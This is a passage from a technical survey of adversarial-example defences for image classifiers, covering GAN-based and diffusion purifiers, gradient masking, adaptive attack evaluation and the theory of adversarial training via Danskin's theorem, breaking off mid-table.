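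*Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) attacks GAN discriminators through this gradient to make them more robust. The method moves each generated image a small distance v along the gradient and penalises the squared change in the discriminator's score, (D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v))². With the textbook objective on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the FID from 34.25 to 24.06, compared with 30.22 for a standard gradient penalty. Zhou and Krähenbühl measured the quality of the generated images, not the accuracy of a classifier, but the improvement suggests that minimax training alone had left the discriminator sensitive to small changes in its input.

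### Redrawing the image

The generator is a more plausible source of protection. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface, often called the data manifold. Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that this surface has gaps where the training data are thin, and that these gaps misplace the boundaries between classes. They cite as evidence that adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool very different ones, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which have only the data set in common. MagNet and Defense-GAN try to return an attacked image to the original surface, while the Minimax Defense is meant to move every image onto a new surface.

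The evidence is also consistent with causes other than gaps in the data. If several classifiers learn similar weights from the same images, a perturbation that follows the signs of one set of weights will also work against the others.

In the published examples, however, the generator blurs backgrounds and fine details, such as a bird's feathers, and strengthens the shapes and symbols on traffic signs. Blurring could remove part of a perturbation, but the generator's architecture does not force it to discard anything. On MNIST, its middle layer holds 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 values, twice as many as the image has pixels.

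The AutoGAN experiments provide some support for this mechanism. They used only the 3s and 7s from MNIST, with four labels instead of two. When Lindqvist and colleagues added random noise to the images, AutoGAN was up to 49 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary classifier with the same layers. Random noise does not target any label, so doubling the labels is unlikely to explain this gain. The generator, or the discriminator's training on its output, probably helped.

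Redrawing the images was not enough to defend against FGSM. Lindqvist and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an ordinary two-label classifier trained on the generator's output. Its accuracy was 50% at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, no better than guessing between two digits, and 1% at ε = 0.3. AutoGAN had reached up to 89% without adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the discriminator and the generator are both necessary. But unlike the discriminator, the replacement classifier had not trained alongside the generator, and it had one label per digit instead of two. Either difference could explain the result. The AutoGAN figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result on the test images within 50 passes.

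The generator's protection also depends on what the attacker computes. In the AutoGAN tests, the attack software received only the discriminator, so it did not account for the generator that the altered images then passed through. Lindqvist and colleagues considered this an advantage, arguing that attackers could reach only the discriminator. But a white-box attacker knows both networks and can compute the gradient of D(G(u)) as a whole.

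A small example shows how different the two tests can be. Divide the 784 pixels into 392 pairs, and suppose a linear classifier has weights of 0.05 and −0.03 in each pair. Let the generator replace both pixels of a pair with their average. The budget is again 0.1.

| Attack | Change in each pair | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | +0.1 and −0.1 | 3.136 |
| Computed on the classifier, tested with the generator | +0.1 and −0.1, which average to 0 | 0 |
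| Computed on both, tested on both | +0.1 and +0.1 | 0.784 |

The generator helps by cutting the largest possible shift to a quarter. But an attack computed on the classifier alone has no effect, so a test that used only this attack would make the system look immune.

### Two labels for every class

Even without a generator, the doubled labels can also defeat an attack. Suppose an attack works on the 2K separate labels and stops as soon as the most probable label changes. If an image of a 3 receives 0.51 for Real-3 and 0.49 for Fake-3, a tiny perturbation that lifts Fake-3 above Real-3 makes the attack stop. The full system still answers "3", because it adds the two probabilities and their sum is still 1.

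FGSM can go wrong in a similar way. Write z_real and z_fake for the network's raw scores for Real-3 and Fake-3, before it converts them to probabilities. When both labels have a probability near ½, the gradient of the loss −log p(Real-3) is about

½ (∇_u z_fake − ∇_u z_real)

The other nine digits hardly affect it, so an FGSM step mostly makes the image look more like a generated 3, and only incidentally like an 8.

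Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, turned this effect into a defence called Target Training. The network trains on every image twice, once with its ordinary label k and once with the label k + K, without a generator or a minimax game. Since the two copies are identical, the best it can do is give each label a probability of ½. The final answer again comes from summing the two labels' probabilities. In one example, a handwritten 0 got probabilities of 0.508 and 0.492 for its two labels before a Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.500 for each afterwards.

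The MNIST network in these experiments has the same layers as the discriminator of the Minimax Defense, and the CIFAR-10 network is nearly the same. The results are therefore close to the missing control experiment:

| | Undefended | Minimax Defense | Doubled labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 0.84% | 98.07% | 96.3–96.6% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 1.12% | 98.87% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 8.73% | 73.90% | 85.6–86.2% |
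| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 8.99% | 76.61% | 86.6% |

Doubled labels alone reproduce nearly all of the gain on MNIST and exceed it on CIFAR-10. The two defences are also closely related. A perfect autoencoder would return every image unchanged, so the discriminator would be trained on identical images labelled Real-k and Fake-k, exactly as in Target Training.

These high accuracies do not show that the doubled-label classifier is robust. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for 100,000 iterations instead of 1,000 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.2%. A longer attack should not make a classifier more accurate if it optimizes the right function. The extra search probably found smaller perturbations that changed the prediction from one label to the other label for the same class.

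A later version of Target Training gives more direct evidence. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, built the addition of the two probabilities into the network as a final layer. The attacks could then use either the whole network or the part below that layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

| Attack | Computed without the summing layer | Computed on the whole network |
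|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale | 76.3% | 7.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L∞) | 84.2% | 21.3% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 72.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner (L2) | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The PGD results come from a classifier that had also trained on PGD images. When PGD used the whole network, this classifier's accuracy fell below the undefended classifier's 10.9%. The same design scored 76.3% when the attack ignored the final summing layer. The network's small size, to which Lindqvist attributed the poor result, therefore cannot explain the gap. Leaving out the summing layer made the attack much weaker, although Lindqvist called this version an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the defence.

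DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner gave almost the same accuracy either way. Both came from the CleverHans software package, while the two attacks that became much stronger came from another package. This may be because the CleverHans attacks read the network's scores before the summing layer in both tests, though Lindqvist does not say so. Lindqvist and Izmailov used CleverHans for all the attacks in their main results.

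If Lindqvist and Izmailov's attacks also operated on the separate labels, the doubling could explain much of the Minimax Defense's accuracy. It would also explain why Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool did so little damage, since these attacks stop at the smallest change that switches the output from one label to another. This is an inference, because Lindqvist and Izmailov do not state which outputs the attacks used.

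### Tests that could separate the explanations

Lindqvist and Izmailov call their attacks white-box, but they do not say whether the gradients passed through the discriminator alone or through both networks. Attacking the generator, the discriminator and the final sum together would show whether either mechanism protects against an attacker who knows about it.

They also did not use PGD, a multi-step attack that was already standard. PGD should do more damage than FGSM under the same budget, and if it does not, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Comparing the two attacks is especially useful for the runs with adversarial training on FGSM images. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* notes that training against weak attacks can make the loss surface so irregular that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

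The FGSM tests stopped at ε = 0.3. A simple check would have been to raise ε to 0.5, where the budget is in effect unlimited because every image can become plain grey. If accuracy stays high even then, the attack is failing for a technical reason. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool tests could have reported the size of the perturbations as well as accuracy.

Isolating the effect of the minimax game also requires a control with the same two networks but no competition between them. One could train the autoencoder to copy its input, then train a doubled-label classifier on real and copied images. If this system were as accurate under attack as the Minimax Defense, the game would have contributed nothing. The undefended classifier in the published tests cannot serve as this control because it lacks the game, the generator and the doubled labels. The tables also omit the Minimax Defense's accuracy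 on clean images, so they do not show how much the defense lowers it.

No one appears to have published an independent test of the Minimax Defense. Lindqvist's work on Target Training keeps the doubled labels but does not use the GAN or the argument about unreachable weights.

### A discriminator tested with and without its generator

Other researchers have combined classifiers with minimax games without relying on unreachable weights. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), for example, trains a classifier against a network that learns to produce attacks, so the game is a form of adversarial training and has no image generator.

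Rob-GAN is closer to the Minimax Defense because its classifier is part of a GAN discriminator. The discriminator has one output for whether an image is real or generated and another for its class. During training, PGD alters the real images before they reach the discriminator. Afterwards, Liu and Hsieh train the class output further on attacked images, both real and generated. At test time the classifier receives the image directly, so PGD does not have to pass through a generator.

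Liu and Hsieh compared this classifier with one that had the same architecture and adversarial training but no generator. On CIFAR-10, the generator raised accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 57.43% at a budget of 0.04. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so this budget is about 5 on the usual 0–255 scale. They also used 143 classes of ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels:

| Budget (pixels from −1 to 1) | Adversarial training alone | With the generator |
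|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

The gain on ImageNet was largest when there was no attack, so part of it is simply better classification. Liu and Hsieh attribute the improvement to the additional images. Adversarial training protects a classifier well around its training images but much less around new ones, and a generator supplies unlimited further images to train on.

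## Attack tests of generator-based defences

Lindqvist and Izmailov's Minimax Defense redraws an image before classifying it, as did three earlier defences, MagNet, APE-GAN and Defense-GAN. The earlier defences put a generative network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove an attacker's changes. All three scored well in their developers' tests, but they lost most of their protection when other researchers used attacks that took the generative network into account.

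### Cleaning the image before classification

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders only on unaltered images. These autoencoders copy natural images well and other images less well. MagNet's detector rejects an image if the copy differs too much from it. Its reformer replaces each remaining image with its copy, which should lie closer to the natural images, and passes the copy to the classifier.

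MagNet correctly handled 92–100% of attacked MNIST digits and 76–100% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack. Rejecting an attacked image counts as handling it correctly, so a larger perturbation can raise the score. When one attack's L2 budget doubled on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. On clean images, MagNet's accuracy was 99.1% for MNIST and 86.8% for CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% and 90.6% for the undefended classifiers.

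The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not MagNet. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knew both could treat them as one larger classifier. When they tested such an attack, accuracy fell to almost zero. They therefore trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. But each attack targeted only one autoencoder. It defeated that one, while accuracy with each of the other seven was about 93%. Seven eighths of 93% is 81%, so the result mostly reflects how often the defender picked an autoencoder that the attacker had not targeted.

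In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to restore images altered by FGSM. Its loss combines the pixel-by-pixel error with a term that rewards fooling a discriminator trained to distinguish restored images from real ones. Under seven attacks, accuracy with this defence was 61–99% on MNIST, 53–81% on CIFAR-10 and 54–74% on ImageNet, whereas the undefended classifiers scored at most 27%. These attacks, too, targeted only the classifier.

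Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), cleans an image u with an ordinary GAN generator G. It searches for the input z that minimises

|G(z) − u|²

and classifies G(z) instead of u. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts. A generator trained on unaltered images should be unable to reproduce the perturbation, so the closest image it can make should be a clean one.

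On MNIST, Defense-GAN kept 92–99% accuracy under three white-box attacks, compared with at most 33% for the undefended classifiers. Samangouei and colleagues attributed part of this robustness to the search, because an attacker must backpropagate through all 200 steps to get a gradient.

### GanDef

GanDef has no image generator. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) trained a classifier on clean images and PGD images, while a discriminator read the classifier's raw class scores and guessed whether the image had been attacked. The classifier has to label the image correctly and also make the discriminator's task hard:

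min over C, max over D of [loss of C on the labels] − c · [loss of D on attacked or clean]

where c is a weight. If the perturbation leaves no trace in the scores, the discriminator can only guess. Training on MNIST fluctuated until Liu and colleagues applied the classifier's penalty to attacked images only. With that change the two networks no longer share a single payoff.

The discriminator made little difference to accuracy. Under four attacks on CIFAR-10, GanDef scored 46–54%. Ordinary adversarial training on the same mixture of images scored 43–52%, and training on PGD images alone scored 48–56%.

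In a variant called GanDef-Comb, the discriminator also flags suspicious images after training. This raised the score under attack to 74–88% but cut accuracy on clean images from 84% to 64%. The attacks aimed to fool only the classifier, so the higher score is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who targets both networks. The attacks had also not reached full strength, since increasing the number of PGD steps from 7 to 20 lowered the score from 80% to 74%.

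### Attacks on the complete systems

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested MagNet in the grey-box setting that Meng and Chen had proposed, where the attacker knows the classifier and MagNet's design but not the autoencoders' weights. They trained their own autoencoders and searched for images that fooled all of them at once. These images also fooled the defender's autoencoders in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, so choosing an autoencoder at random gave almost no protection.

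Carlini and Wagner attacked APE-GAN with their standard method, treating the generator and classifier as a single network, and succeeded on every image. The images cleaned by the generator were on average further from the originals than the attacked images were.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST. Their attacker knew both networks and everything else except the random numbers drawn during the test. They first looked for adversarial images among those the generator can produce, and always found one close to the original digit. Even a perfect search by Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, so the principle behind the defence offers no protection.

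Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect and often moves these images elsewhere, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues then used an approximate gradient for the search and reduced accuracy to 55%. Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore seems to come from errors in its search. PixelDefend cleans images with a different kind of generative model. The same approach cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9% at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

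Several of these attacks had no size limit, so the table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations that fooled each system, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Data | Classifier alone | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Defense-GAN with a perfect search | MNIST | 1.45 | About 2.1 |

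The defences make the attacker's task slightly harder, but the image changes it requires remain small. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.72 is as large as shifting every colour value by about 3 on the 0–255 scale.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend are examples of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves an attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.48 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But increasing that pixel by 0.03 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1. An attacker can obtain a useful gradient by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation.

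Masking can also come from randomness, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, or from a long chain of computations, along which gradients can shrink towards zero or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and of these, six failed completely and Defense-GAN failed in part.

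They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack, by someone who does not know the weights, does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random changes within the budget cause errors where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy hardly falls as ε grows.

In each case, an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget does no better than a weaker one, although the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one's result.

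Defense-GAN's published results already contained one of these signs. The accuracies below are for one of the classifiers under FGSM at ε = 0.3, and the black-box ranges cover two substitute networks. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures.

| | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 21.7% | 54–63% |
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 98.8% | 91–93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, no defence | 10.2% | 37–51% |
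| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 87.9% | 48–59% |

Knowing an undefended classifier's weights helps an attacker a great deal, but an attacker with full knowledge does worse against Defense-GAN than one with none.

The effect of search length also suggests gradient masking. Increasing the search from 25 steps to 200 raised accuracy under white-box FGSM from 94.7% to 98.8%. Under black-box FGSM, accuracy eventually fell as the search got longer, because the generator reproduced part of the perturbation. The longer search therefore blocked the gradient better but did not remove the perturbation better.

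The Minimax Defense shows two of the signs. Its accuracy stayed the same over a twentyfold range of ε, and attacks without a size limit nearly always failed.

A defence can be weak without showing any of these warning signs. APE-GAN's gradients were usable, and its accuracy on MNIST fell as it should when the attack grew stronger, from 99% at an FGSM budget of 0.1 to 79% at 0.4. But its tests were misleading because they attacked the classifier without the generator.

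### Adaptive attacks

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one without new techniques. The original attacks had usually left out part of the defence or optimised the wrong objective.

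One of the thirteen defences was a generative classifier, which scores each class by how well a model of that class explains the image. Earlier attacks had failed to reduce its accuracy on MNIST to zero, even at ε = 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in its score differed much between classes. An attack on that term reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

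Another defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15% when the attack averaged gradients over many random deletions.

The tested defence most similar to a discriminator used as a classifier was a set of ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each detector had learned to give low scores to attacked images from other classes, and the defence predicted the class with the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can fail to change the prediction because the correct class's score may rise by just as much. Tramèr and colleagues instead increased the difference between a wrong class's score and all the others. This reduced accuracy under attack from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

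An attack on the separate labels of the Minimax Defense would have the same fault as the original attack on these detectors.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. So surviving a fixed list of attacks is only a basic check. AutoAttack, a widely used set of automatic attacks, had been run on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. It only partly succeeded on two of them, while the hand-designed attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely on both.

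### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for cleaning images. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image, which drowns out the perturbation, and then removes the noise in many small steps. The classifier needs no retraining. But the long chain of steps and the randomness are known causes of gradient masking, and computing an exact gradient through the whole chain normally takes a lot of memory.

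The best-known purifier, DiffPure, had a reported accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, in a test that used approximate gradients. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made exact gradients practical by recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing the whole computation. They also reran an earlier attack, DiffAttack, for comparison. The table gives accuracy when the classifier averages its output over 50 purified versions of each image.

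| Purifier | Clean images | DiffAttack | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, as in DiffPure | 93.3% | 61.6% | 42.8% |
| Diffusion in discrete steps | 92.9% | 67.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | 85.7% | – | 6.1% |

The diffusion purifiers still give some protection, unlike the energy-based one, but much less than the earlier tests suggested.

Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A purifier sometimes by chance changes an image so much that the classifier mislabels it, and a tester who stops at the first wrong label would count this as a successful attack. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the attacked images and classifying them again with fresh noise.

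In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier that used little compute left accuracy at 69%. A longer attack, with 100 PGD steps, lowered worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly, though some of the errors may be due to chance. This attack ran for two days on two data-centre processors. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that making attacks take longer does not make a defence more robust.

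Researchers testing purifiers in 2026 commonly use PGD and average each gradient over about 20 random draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps with exact gradients, and warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *NADD* (2026) also averages over 20 draws, but uses approximate gradients where exact ones are impractical to compute. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness from purification and assumes that the attacker knows even the random seed, but its attack also uses an approximate gradient.

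*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) applies several checks to purifiers for the web pages that AI agents view. Running the attack longer, with one more restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15, so the main attack on the second purifier had stopped too early. Classifying the attacked pages again with fresh noise changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points.

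The attack budget also went up to 128 on the 0–255 scale, enough to turn any page plain grey. At that budget, accuracy on ten pages was still 30% for one purifier and 35% for the other. If guessing would score lower, a stronger attack was possible.

### A test protocol for a discriminator used as a classifier

The failures of earlier defences suggest what a discriminator used as a classifier should have to survive:

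1. The developers publish the code and weights and make a specific claim, such as 90% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 against an attacker who knows both networks and how the system combines their outputs.
2. The attack treats the generator, the discriminator and the final sum over labels as one function. It increases the lead of a wrong class's summed probability over the correct class's. The answer is wrong exactly when some wrong class is ahead.
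3. PGD uses exact gradients, starts from several random points and tries each wrong class in turn. Testers add steps until accuracy stops falling. If the defence is random, they average over its noise and check the results with fresh noise.
4. Testers also try random noise, attacks that need only the predicted label, and adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of the system. None of these should do more damage than PGD.
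5. Testers raise ε in stages to 0.5 and check that accuracy falls to nearly zero.
6. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool 40% of the images but never the same ones, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own, but together they leave 20%.
7. The same tests cover the discriminator without its generator, an ordinary classifier of the same size, and that classifier after adversarial training. The developers report accuracy on clean images for all of them.
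8. Researchers who did not build the defence study how it works and design an attack on its weakest part.

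## What is proved about adversarial training

Adversarial training looks like GDA, since one player lowers a loss that the other raises. But a GAN's discriminator keeps its weights from one update to the next, while an attacker's perturbation lasts for a single batch. Mądry and colleagues restart PGD for every batch, so only the classifier's weights w carry over, and training is close to ordinary minimisation of the worst-case loss

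Φ(w) = E[ max over δ of L(w, u + δ, k) ]

with an approximate search in place of the exact maximum.

This shortcut is impractical for GANs, and in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher treats GANs as a problem that needs other methods. The theorems below are about a classifier that moves first, so they do not cover the Minimax Defense, whose classifier is the max-player.

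### Gradient descent with a max-oracle

Jin and colleagues analyse this kind of training for a general payoff f(x, y). They assume a max-oracle, a procedure that takes any x and returns a y whose payoff is within τ of the highest possible for that x. Each step moves x down the gradient of f with y fixed, and the oracle then finds a new y.

On f(x, y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, an exact oracle returns y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. Each step moves x towards 0 by η until x is within η of 0, after which x oscillates around 0. GDA spirals away from the solution at (0, 0).

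The payoff after the best reply is Φ(x) = |x|, which has a kink at its minimum although f is smooth. Kinks appear because the best reply can jump. They also make progress hard to measure, since the slope of |x| is 1 at x = 0.1 and still 1 at x = 0.000001. Jin and colleagues therefore measure the slope of a smoothed version of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

Φ_env(x) = min over x′ of [ Φ(x′) + M|x − x′|² ]

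Here M bounds how fast the gradient of f changes. The envelope at x is the lowest value, over all points y, of Φ(y) plus a penalty for the distance between x and y. When Φ(x) = |x| and M = 1, the envelope equals x² for |x| at most ½, so its slope is 2x and shrinks as x approaches the kink at 0. In general, if the envelope has a small slope s at x, then x lies within s/(2M) of a point where Φ is stationary up to an error of s.

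Suppose that f changes by at most G times the distance moved, and that the algorithm takes T + 1 steps of size c/√(T + 1). For an iterate x̄ picked at random from the run, the theorem states that

E|∇Φ_env(x̄)|² ≤ 2(D + MG²c²) / (c√(T + 1)) + 4Mτ

where D is the gap between the envelope at the start and the minimum of Φ. The first term shrinks as training goes on, though slowly. If D, M, G and c are all 1, it is 0.04 after 10,000 steps, and reducing it tenfold takes a million. The second term comes from the oracle's error and never shrinks. At τ = 0.01 it is also 0.04, so however long training continues after the first 10,000 steps, the bound can at most halve.

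The theorem rules out the endless cycles that GDA can fall into, without requiring f to be concave in y. But it assumes a procedure that solves the inner problem almost exactly for every x, and finding a global maximum of a non-concave function is NP-hard in general. It also guarantees only a nearly stationary point of Φ, where the worst-case loss may still be high.

### When the inner search is short

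PGD climbs towards a nearby local maximum, so it is not a max-oracle. Nobody can tell how far below the global maximum it has stopped, so the error τ is unknown, and if τ is large the theorem guarantees very little. Training lowers the loss at the points where PGD stops, and that loss can differ from the worst-case loss.

The payoff that the inner search finds can even fall while the true maximum rises. Take f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y again, with its two peaks near y = −π and y = π, and suppose every inner search starts from y = −1. It always climbs to the peak near −π, where the gradient in x is about −0.6, so gradient descent pushes x from 0 up to its limit of 1. The payoff at that peak falls from 1 to 0.39, while the payoff at the other peak, which the search never visits, rises from 1 to 1.65.

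Random starting points protect against this failure, because some searches reach the other peak. For a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points per image and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. A long enough search therefore probably gets close to the highest loss PGD can find, although Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. A single step is much less reliable. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM images had no accuracy left under PGD.

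### Danskin's theorem

Even with a perfect attack, it isn't obvious how to differentiate Φ, because the worst perturbation δ depends on the weights w. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows when a trainer can ignore this dependence.

Let g(w, δ) be the loss on one image, and let δ range over a closed, bounded set. Suppose that g is differentiable in w, with a gradient that is continuous in both variables. Then Φ(w) = max over δ of g(w, δ) has a slope in every direction h:

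Φ′(w; h) = max over worst-case δ of h · ∇_w g(w, δ)

where "worst-case δ" means every perturbation that attains the maximum at w. If there is only one, called δ*, then Φ is differentiable at w and its gradient is ∇_w g(w, δ*). The trainer can find the attack, freeze it and differentiate the loss as usual.

The theorem assumes exact maximisation and smoothness, and real training violates both. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. Networks also contain units with kinks. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version that allows them, but that version still needs a true maximiser, and a wrong maximiser can give a zero gradient and stall training. This can happen even when the error is small. For the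 function xy at x = 0.01, choosing y = 0 gives a value within 0.01 of the maximum, but the gradient in x is zero, so x stops moving.

Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks are too rare to matter in practice. For local maxima, they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the global one. A step then lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region. In the example with two peaks, the negative values of y form such a region, and the payoff fell there while the true worst case rose.

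### The gap in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that if δ is any worst-case perturbation and the gradient of the loss there is not zero, then a step against that gradient lowers Φ. Their proof sets h = ∇_w g(w, δ) and shows that the slope of Φ along h is at least |h|², which is positive, so Φ rises along h. They conclude that Φ falls along −h.

If the function were differentiable, −h would be a descent direction, but a function with a kink can rise in both directions. Danskin's formula gives the slope along −h as the largest value of −h · ∇_w g over all the tied perturbations. If one of these gradients has a negative inner product with h, the slope is positive. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found this error. Cevher, a co-author, illustrates it with the product xδ, where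 δ lies between −1 and 1, so that the maximum over δ is Φ = |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, but a step to the left, against that gradient, raises Φ.

In that example x = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction would have helped. A second variable shows that the corollary can also fail where improvement is possible. Let the weights be a and b, and let

Φ(a, b) = a + 2|b| = max over δ between −1 and 1 of (a + 2bδ)

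At b = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2). A step of size η against it leads to (a − η, −2η), where the worst-case loss Φ is a − η + 4η, an increase of 3η for every step size. Choosing δ = −1 gives the gradient (1, −2) and the same increase. A step of size η along (−1, 0), however, lowers Φ by η.

The error doesn't contradict the max-oracle theorem, which doesn't guarantee that each step lowers Φ. Suppose b starts at 0.001 and η is 0.1. The first step takes b to −0.199 and raises Φ by 0.296. The second returns b to 0.001, and over the two steps, a and Φ each fall by 0.2. Training zigzags across the kink but still makes progress on average. The stronger claim, that every step against the gradient at a worst-case perturbation makes the classifier more robust, is false.

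### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to text classifiers, describes the procedure:

1. Find several adversarial examples for each input in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss for each set of examples.
3. Among all weighted averages of these gradients, find the shortest vector v.
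4. Step in the direction −v.

In the example above, the shortest weighted average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), and stepping against it lowers Φ. This works because, if v is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, v · g is at least |v|² for every gradient g in the collection, so a small step along −v lowers the loss at all the tied perturbations. If v is zero, no direction lowers them all.

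When the loss is convex in the weights, the weighted averages are exactly the subgradients of Φ, which are the slopes of the lines or planes that touch Φ from below. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives this form of Danskin's theorem.

If the worst-case perturbation is unique, there is only one gradient to average, and the original corollary is correct. It is unique if the loss is strictly concave in δ, for example. It is also unique for a linear classifier with no zero weights, at least when a lower score for the correct label always means a higher loss, because the attacker then moves each pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. For deep networks, Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, call uniqueness too strong an assumption in most real situations.

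Measurements support them, at least roughly. Mądry and colleagues found that local maxima for the same image had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Cevher reports the same pattern. Exact ties are probably rare at any given moment, but near-ties cause the same trouble unless the steps are very small. With b = 0.001 in the example, the first step lowers Φ only if η is below about 0.0013. Training may also make near-ties more common, since lowering the highest of several peaks brings it level with the next.

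Early in training on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. PGD training did better on standard networks, which have non-smooth activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The flaw in the proof is certain, but nobody has shown that it does much harm to standard training.

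### Retraining to the end in every round

When a linear classifier gives a feature zero weight, the attacker's options for that feature are tied, because changing it doesn't affect the score. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a game in which the right weights are often zero. Given the label k, which is +1 or −1, the features are independent and feature i has mean kμ_i. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − k·score), plus a penalty on the squared size of its weights. A feature is non-robust if |μ_i| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average connection with the label.

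The players alternate best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, the classifier trains to its optimum on the perturbed data, and the attacker starts again. Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02:

| Current weight | Attacker's shift for label +1 | Mean after the attack | Sign of the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
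| Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |

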